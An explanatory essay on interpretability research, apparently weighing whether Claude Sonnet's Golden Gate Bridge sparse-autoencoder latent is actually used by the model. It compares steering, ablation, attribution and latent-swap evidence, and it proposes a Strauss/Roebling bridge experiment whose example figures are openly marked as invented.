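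Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, asks whether a latent's properties can predict how cleanly it will steer. Duan tested 300 latents in each of four models, adding one unit of a latent's decoder vector at the last token. Duan measured cleanness by whether the added vector changed the next-token scores in the same direction across contexts, and by how many latents in a later layer it disturbed relative to the size of its effect on those scores.

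In GPT-2 small, the best single predictor of how many later latents the push disturbed was crowding, which is how similar a latent's decoder direction is to those of its nearest neighbors. The rank correlation was 0.47. If Sonnet worked the same way, the bridge latent's many San Francisco neighbors would be a reason to expect broad side effects. But the best predictor was different in other models. In Llama-3.1-8B, it was how strongly the latent's direction directly affects next-token scores, the first term in the formula for word promotion.

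Duan also measured how consistently pushing on a latent changes the word scores across contexts, on a scale where 1 means the changes always fall along the same line. Groups of latents averaged between 0.54 and 0.88 in the two smallest models, GPT-2 small and Pythia-70M, but about 0.2 in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Later layers in the larger models may do more with a direction than promote the same few words. The standard push may also have been weaker relative to the activity in those models, so model size is not the only possible explanation.

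### How far the small models are a guide

Most of this evidence comes from models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters, and Sonnet is presumably much larger. The specific numbers therefore do not apply to Sonnet, but the general finding that a latent's label can fail to predict its effects does, because Anthropic observed it there too. The 29 latents in Anthropic's follow-up are the best guide to the bridge latent's useful range, but they concern opinions and social bias, which are probably more entangled with other subjects than a landmark is.

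The dictionaries also differ in size. Anthropic suggested that a larger dictionary might have latents with more precise effects, but did not test this. When Duan replaced a dictionary of 32,000 latents for Llama with one of 128,000, side effects remained predictable, but choosing latents by their predicted side effects helped less reliably. The bridge latent's dictionary is about 250 times larger than Duan's larger one.

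## Whether the model uses the latent in ordinary answers

Steering shows what happens when a latent is forced on. To find out whether Sonnet uses the latent in ordinary answers, researchers would have to turn it off where it is normally active, which is called ablation, and see what Sonnet gets wrong. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, treats this as the difference between sufficiency and necessity. Steering suggests that a latent is enough to produce a behavior in some context, while ablation suggests that the behavior depends on the latent for the inputs tested. Either can be true without the other. For example, forcing a latent on might produce a behavior that the model normally produces without it.

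All the published causal evidence about the bridge latent comes from forcing it on. Templeton and colleagues clamped it to ten times its maximum activation and showed what Sonnet wrote. They don't report turning it off or estimating how much it contributed to any of Sonnet's ordinary answers. They did both for some other latents, but the prompts they studied in detail had nothing to do with the bridge, and the latents in those studies came from the smallest dictionary, which doesn't contain the bridge latent (34M/31164353).

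Turning the latent off during the question about Sonnet's physical form would have changed nothing, because Templeton and colleagues steered on prompts where the latent was already inactive. Setting a latent to zero changes the residual stream from x to x − au, where a is the latent's activation and u is its decoder direction. When a is already zero, the residual stream stays the same.

A question about the bridge itself would be a better test. Beckmann and Queloz write that the latent allows the model to answer questions such as "What's the orange bridge in SF called?" This is plausible, but nobody has published a test that ablates the latent while the model answers that question.

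### Ablation and attribution

In an ablation, Templeton and colleagues clamped a latent to zero at one token position, ran the rest of the model, and measured how the scores for the next token changed. They subtracted the score of a baseline answer, such as another city, from the score of the expected answer. This cancels out anything that raises both scores equally, such as a general tendency to name a city.

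Ablation is slow because every active latent at every position needs its own run of the model. With 300 active latents per token, a prompt of 15 tokens would need 4,500 runs. Attribution is a quicker estimate:

attribution = a (u · g)

Here g is the gradient of the difference between the two scores with respect to the residual stream. It gives the rate at which that difference changes as the stream moves slightly in each direction. The dot product u · g therefore estimates the effect of adding one unit of the latent's direction, and multiplying it by a estimates the effect of the latent's whole contribution to the stream.

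Suppose a = 8 and u · g = 0.05. The attribution is then 0.4, so removing the latent should reduce the answer's lead over the baseline by 0.4. This divides the answer's odds relative to the baseline by e^0.4, or about 1.5. The true effect may differ because the later layers aren't linear, which makes the gradient exact only for tiny changes.

The formula also shows how a very active latent can be unimportant. If a = 20 and u · g = 0.001, the attribution is 0.02. A latent with a = 2 and u · g = 0.3 has an attribution of 0.6, thirty times as large.

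### The capital of Kobe Bryant's state

Templeton and colleagues asked Sonnet to complete "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". The answer is Sacramento, and they used Albany as the baseline because it was Sonnet's most likely alternative among capitals that are a single token. The prompt doesn't name the team, city or state, so Sonnet has to work out the state from the player and then the capital from the state.

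The five latents with the largest ablation effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. The same five had the highest attributions, in a slightly different order. But the Lakers latent was only the 70th most active on the prompt, and the California latent was 97th. Eight of the ten latents with the highest attributions were among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with three of the ten most active.

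To check whether these latents mattered only because they concern basketball and California in general, the researchers asked the model for the biggest rival of Bryant's team, where the expected answer begins with "Boston". The Bryant and Lakers latents again had the largest effects, followed by latents for rivalries, enemies and competitors. The California and Los Angeles latents now had little effect, which makes sense because the answer doesn't depend on the state.

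Templeton and colleagues call the example somewhat cherry-picked. With other baselines, they sometimes found latents broadly related to trivia or geography instead. On some other prompts, the influential latents mostly reflected the input or the output, with no visible steps in between. This may be because the relevant computation happened before or after the middle layer.

The researchers also studied a prompt in which John says he wants to be alone, and Sonnet has to complete "John feels" with "sad" or "happy". Across this prompt and the Sacramento one, ablation effects correlated at about 0.81 with attribution but only 0.12 with activation. Squaring these correlations shows that attribution accounts for about 66% of the variation in effects and activation for just over 1%.

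This weakens the inference that a model uses a latent because that latent is the most active. The bridge latent ranked first on the six Wikipedia sentences, on the photograph and on the word "Bridge", but all three rankings were by activation, so they are not evidence that Sonnet relies on it. A latent can rank first by activation and barely affect the answer, while one ranked 97th can be essential. Activation is still of some use as a guide, since a latent for wanting to be alone ranked near the top by both measures on the prompt about John. Two prompts are also a small basis for a general rule.

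Some general evidence suggests that models rely on latents. In April 2024, Anthropic described a preliminary experiment on a four-layer model in which it set latents to zero or doubled them wherever they were active. This harmed the model's predictions more than other changes of the same size. So an average latent probably matters more than an arbitrary direction, though this doesn't show that any particular latent matters in the way its label suggests.

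### Swapping Texas for California

A more informative test replaces one latent's content with another's. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a dictionary of 30 million latents across all the model's layers. The model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Tracing the connections between latents suggested that latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas, which combine with latents for capitals to produce "Austin".

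The researchers first tested this by suppressing groups of latents. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas group but had little effect on the latents that make the model name a capital, and the model named the capitals of other states. Suppressing the latents for naming a capital made the model answer with something that wasn't a capital.

They then took the California latents from a matching prompt about Oakland. When they suppressed the Texas latents in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

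The swap is better evidence of representation than Sonnet's claim to be the Golden Gate Bridge. Word promotion could explain why Sonnet talked about the bridge, but in the swap the researchers replaced Texas with California and Haiku answered Sacramento. The later layers apparently combined the new state with the question, as they normally do with Texas. Haiku's answer was wrong for Dallas but correct for the state that its altered activity indicated. This is close to what Harding's misrepresentation condition requires, although Harding's own test shifts the activity toward the truth.

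The swap used groups of latents, so it doesn't show that any single latent represents Texas. The researchers also pushed activity outside its normal range by setting the latents they suppressed to negative multiples of their usual values. When they swapped in places that aren't US states, they sometimes needed larger activations to change the answer, perhaps because such places fit less naturally into the computation. They also found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that operates alongside the route through Texas. These results come from cases where their tracing method worked, and it gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

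### Stricter tests in 2026

The most relevant later result for the bridge latent comes from *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026), which separates whether a latent can control a behavior from whether the model uses it for that behavior. The paper tests latents that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones. Earlier work had shown that steering with these latents affects whether a model declines to answer a question. The new test instead swapped their naturally occurring values between paired prompts about known and unknown entities. This transferred only a small fraction of the normal difference in how often the model declined. These latents can therefore control the behavior under strong steering, but they account for little of it in ordinary use. For the bridge latent, only control under steering has been shown.

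Even a swap that changes the answer may reproduce only part of the effect of a real change of subject. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how large that part is in *Cross-Prompt Reuse of Entity-Replacement Responses*. In one example, they replaced SLIB with JDeveloper, an Oracle programming tool written in Java, in questions about a program's developer and its programming language. They recorded how the replacement changed the model's activity in one kind of question, added that change to the other kind, and compared the result with that of rewriting the second question.

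On two models with about a billion parameters or fewer, the transferred change had 45% and 49% less error than a prediction of no change. But it mostly reproduced a shift common to both questions, such as making "Oracle" more likely whether the question was about the developer or the language. It did not reliably reproduce the part that depends on the question, which makes "Oracle" more likely for the developer and "Java" more likely for the language. The researchers did find some dependence on the question in further tests. In the bridge case, a single changed answer would therefore be weak evidence, because a Brooklyn Bridge latent could make Sonnet say "New York" just by making "New York" more likely in every answer.

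Two other works swap the whole internal state of models that reason in internal vectors instead of written text. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) pairs problems that end with the same input but have different intermediate results. Copying the state from the first problem into the second at the first three positions made the model give the first problem's answer in 90.1%, 80.1% and 71.5% of cases, respectively. A few positions later, this fell to 0.5%. A swap can therefore fail because it comes after the model has already used the information.

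*SCIT* (2026) shows why successfully swapping the whole state wouldn't establish that one direction is responsible. Copying the state from an exactly matching context almost always produced the intended answer. When researchers instead pushed the state along a direction from which they could read a variable, the reading changed strongly, but this did not produce the intended answer.

### An experiment for the bridge

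Anthropic could run a comparable experiment on Sonnet, whose weights it has committed to preserving. The prompts should depend on the bridge without naming it. Joseph Strauss was the Golden Gate Bridge's chief engineer, and John Roebling designed the Brooklyn Bridge, so the following prompts would form a matched set:

| Prompt | With Strauss | With Roebling |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of the state with this engineer's most famous bridge is | Sacramento | Albany |
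| The year in which this engineer's most famous bridge opened was | 1937 | 1883 |

None of the answers names a bridge or its city. The researchers would need many such descriptions, because Sonnet might associate Strauss with California directly, much as Haiku had a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. They would then record whether the bridge latent is active on the prompts that Sonnet answers correctly. If Sonnet often answered correctly while the latent was inactive, it would have a way of representing the bridge without the latent.

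The simplest intervention is to ablate the bridge latent at every token where it is active. If the latent represents the bridge, this should make both "Sacramento" and "1937" less likely. Ablating a direction for San Francisco or California might also make "Sacramento" less likely, but it should affect "1937" less. Questions about Alcatraz would be a useful control, but the latent may be inactive on them, in which case ablation would do nothing. For a fair comparison, the researchers should subtract the same amount of the bridge direction from the Alcatraz prompts as from the bridge prompts.

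If ablating the latent alone changed little, they should ablate it together with the latents that are active alongside it. Suppose that "Sacramento" normally leads "Albany" by 6 in score, and the lead changes as follows (these numbers are invented):

| Latents ablated | Lead of "Sacramento" over "Albany" |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| The bridge latent | 5.5 |
| Its companions | 4 |
| The bridge latent and its companions | 0 |

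The bridge latent adds only 0.5 to the lead when its companions are active, but 4 when they are ablated. It carries enough information to support the answer, although Sonnet normally has the same information elsewhere. If ablating all of the latents together had left the lead at 3.9, the bridge latent would contribute almost nothing in either case. Removing random directions of the same size would show how much of the damage comes simply from disturbing the activity by that amount.

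For the swap, the researchers would remove the bridge latent's contribution from the Strauss prompt and add that of a Brooklyn Bridge latent, if the dictionary has one:

x′ = x − au + bv

Here v is the Brooklyn latent's decoder direction and b is that latent's activation at the corresponding token of the Roebling prompt. Both changes keep the latents' activations within their normal ranges, unlike clamping to ten times the maximum.

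We can use the two questions to separate the effects as Chen and colleagues did. For the question about the capital, we measure how much the swap raises the log-odds of "Albany" against "1883". For the question about the year, we measure how much it raises the log-odds of "1883" against "Albany". If the changes are +3 and +2, they average 2.5, and the swap has moved the model strongly toward the correct answer for Brooklyn on each question. If they are +3 and −1, they average only 1, and most of the effect is a general push toward "Albany".

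The two readings of the bridge latent predict different results:

| Intervention | Concept representation | Associated direction |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate the bridge latent alone | Both answers become less likely, unless other latents make up for it | Little changes, or mainly the capital is affected |
| Ablate its companions as well | The bridge latent now makes a large difference to both answers | The bridge latent still makes little difference, or affects only the capital |
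| Swap in the Brooklyn latent | The answers move toward Albany and 1883 respectively | Nothing changes, or New York becomes likelier whatever the question |

### Other places the information could be

Because of the backup mechanisms that Harding warned about, ablating the latent without changing the model's answers would not prove that the latent is unused. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the latents behind chatbots' personas, reports that in a preliminary check, ablating a single latent rarely changed the behavior known to be tied to it. The paper explains that several latents can carry the same information, and that a model can recover information removed from one token by using another. The researchers therefore preferred steering in both directions, which avoids the problem of backups but can't distinguish a latent that the model uses along with several others from one that controls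 the behavior only when steered.

Ablating a latent leaves the autoencoder's large reconstruction error in place. If that error contains information about the bridge, Sonnet could use it as a backup and answer correctly even if the researchers ablated every relevant latent in the dictionary.

One way to check is to leave the error out of both the normal run and the ablated one, as Hoang and colleagues do. If ablating the bridge latent affects the answers only when the error is missing, the error normally serves as a backup. But this test requires Sonnet to answer the questions correctly without the error, and losing so much of its activity might prevent that.

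Swapping the whole residual-stream vector gives a more useful reference point. The researchers would copy the vectors from the Roebling prompt into the Strauss prompt at the tokens that describe the bridge. If Sonnet still answered "Sacramento", the information would already have moved to other tokens by the middle layer, and swapping latents at those positions couldn't be expected to work either. If it answered "Albany", they could repeat the swap with only the two bridge latents, then with the companion latents, and then with only the reconstruction error. If the full swap moved the scores by 8 toward "Albany" and the two bridge latents alone moved them by 2, the latents would reproduce a quarter of the full effect. If swapping the error alone moved the scores by 6, most of what Sonnet uses to tell the two bridges apart would lie outside the dictionary.
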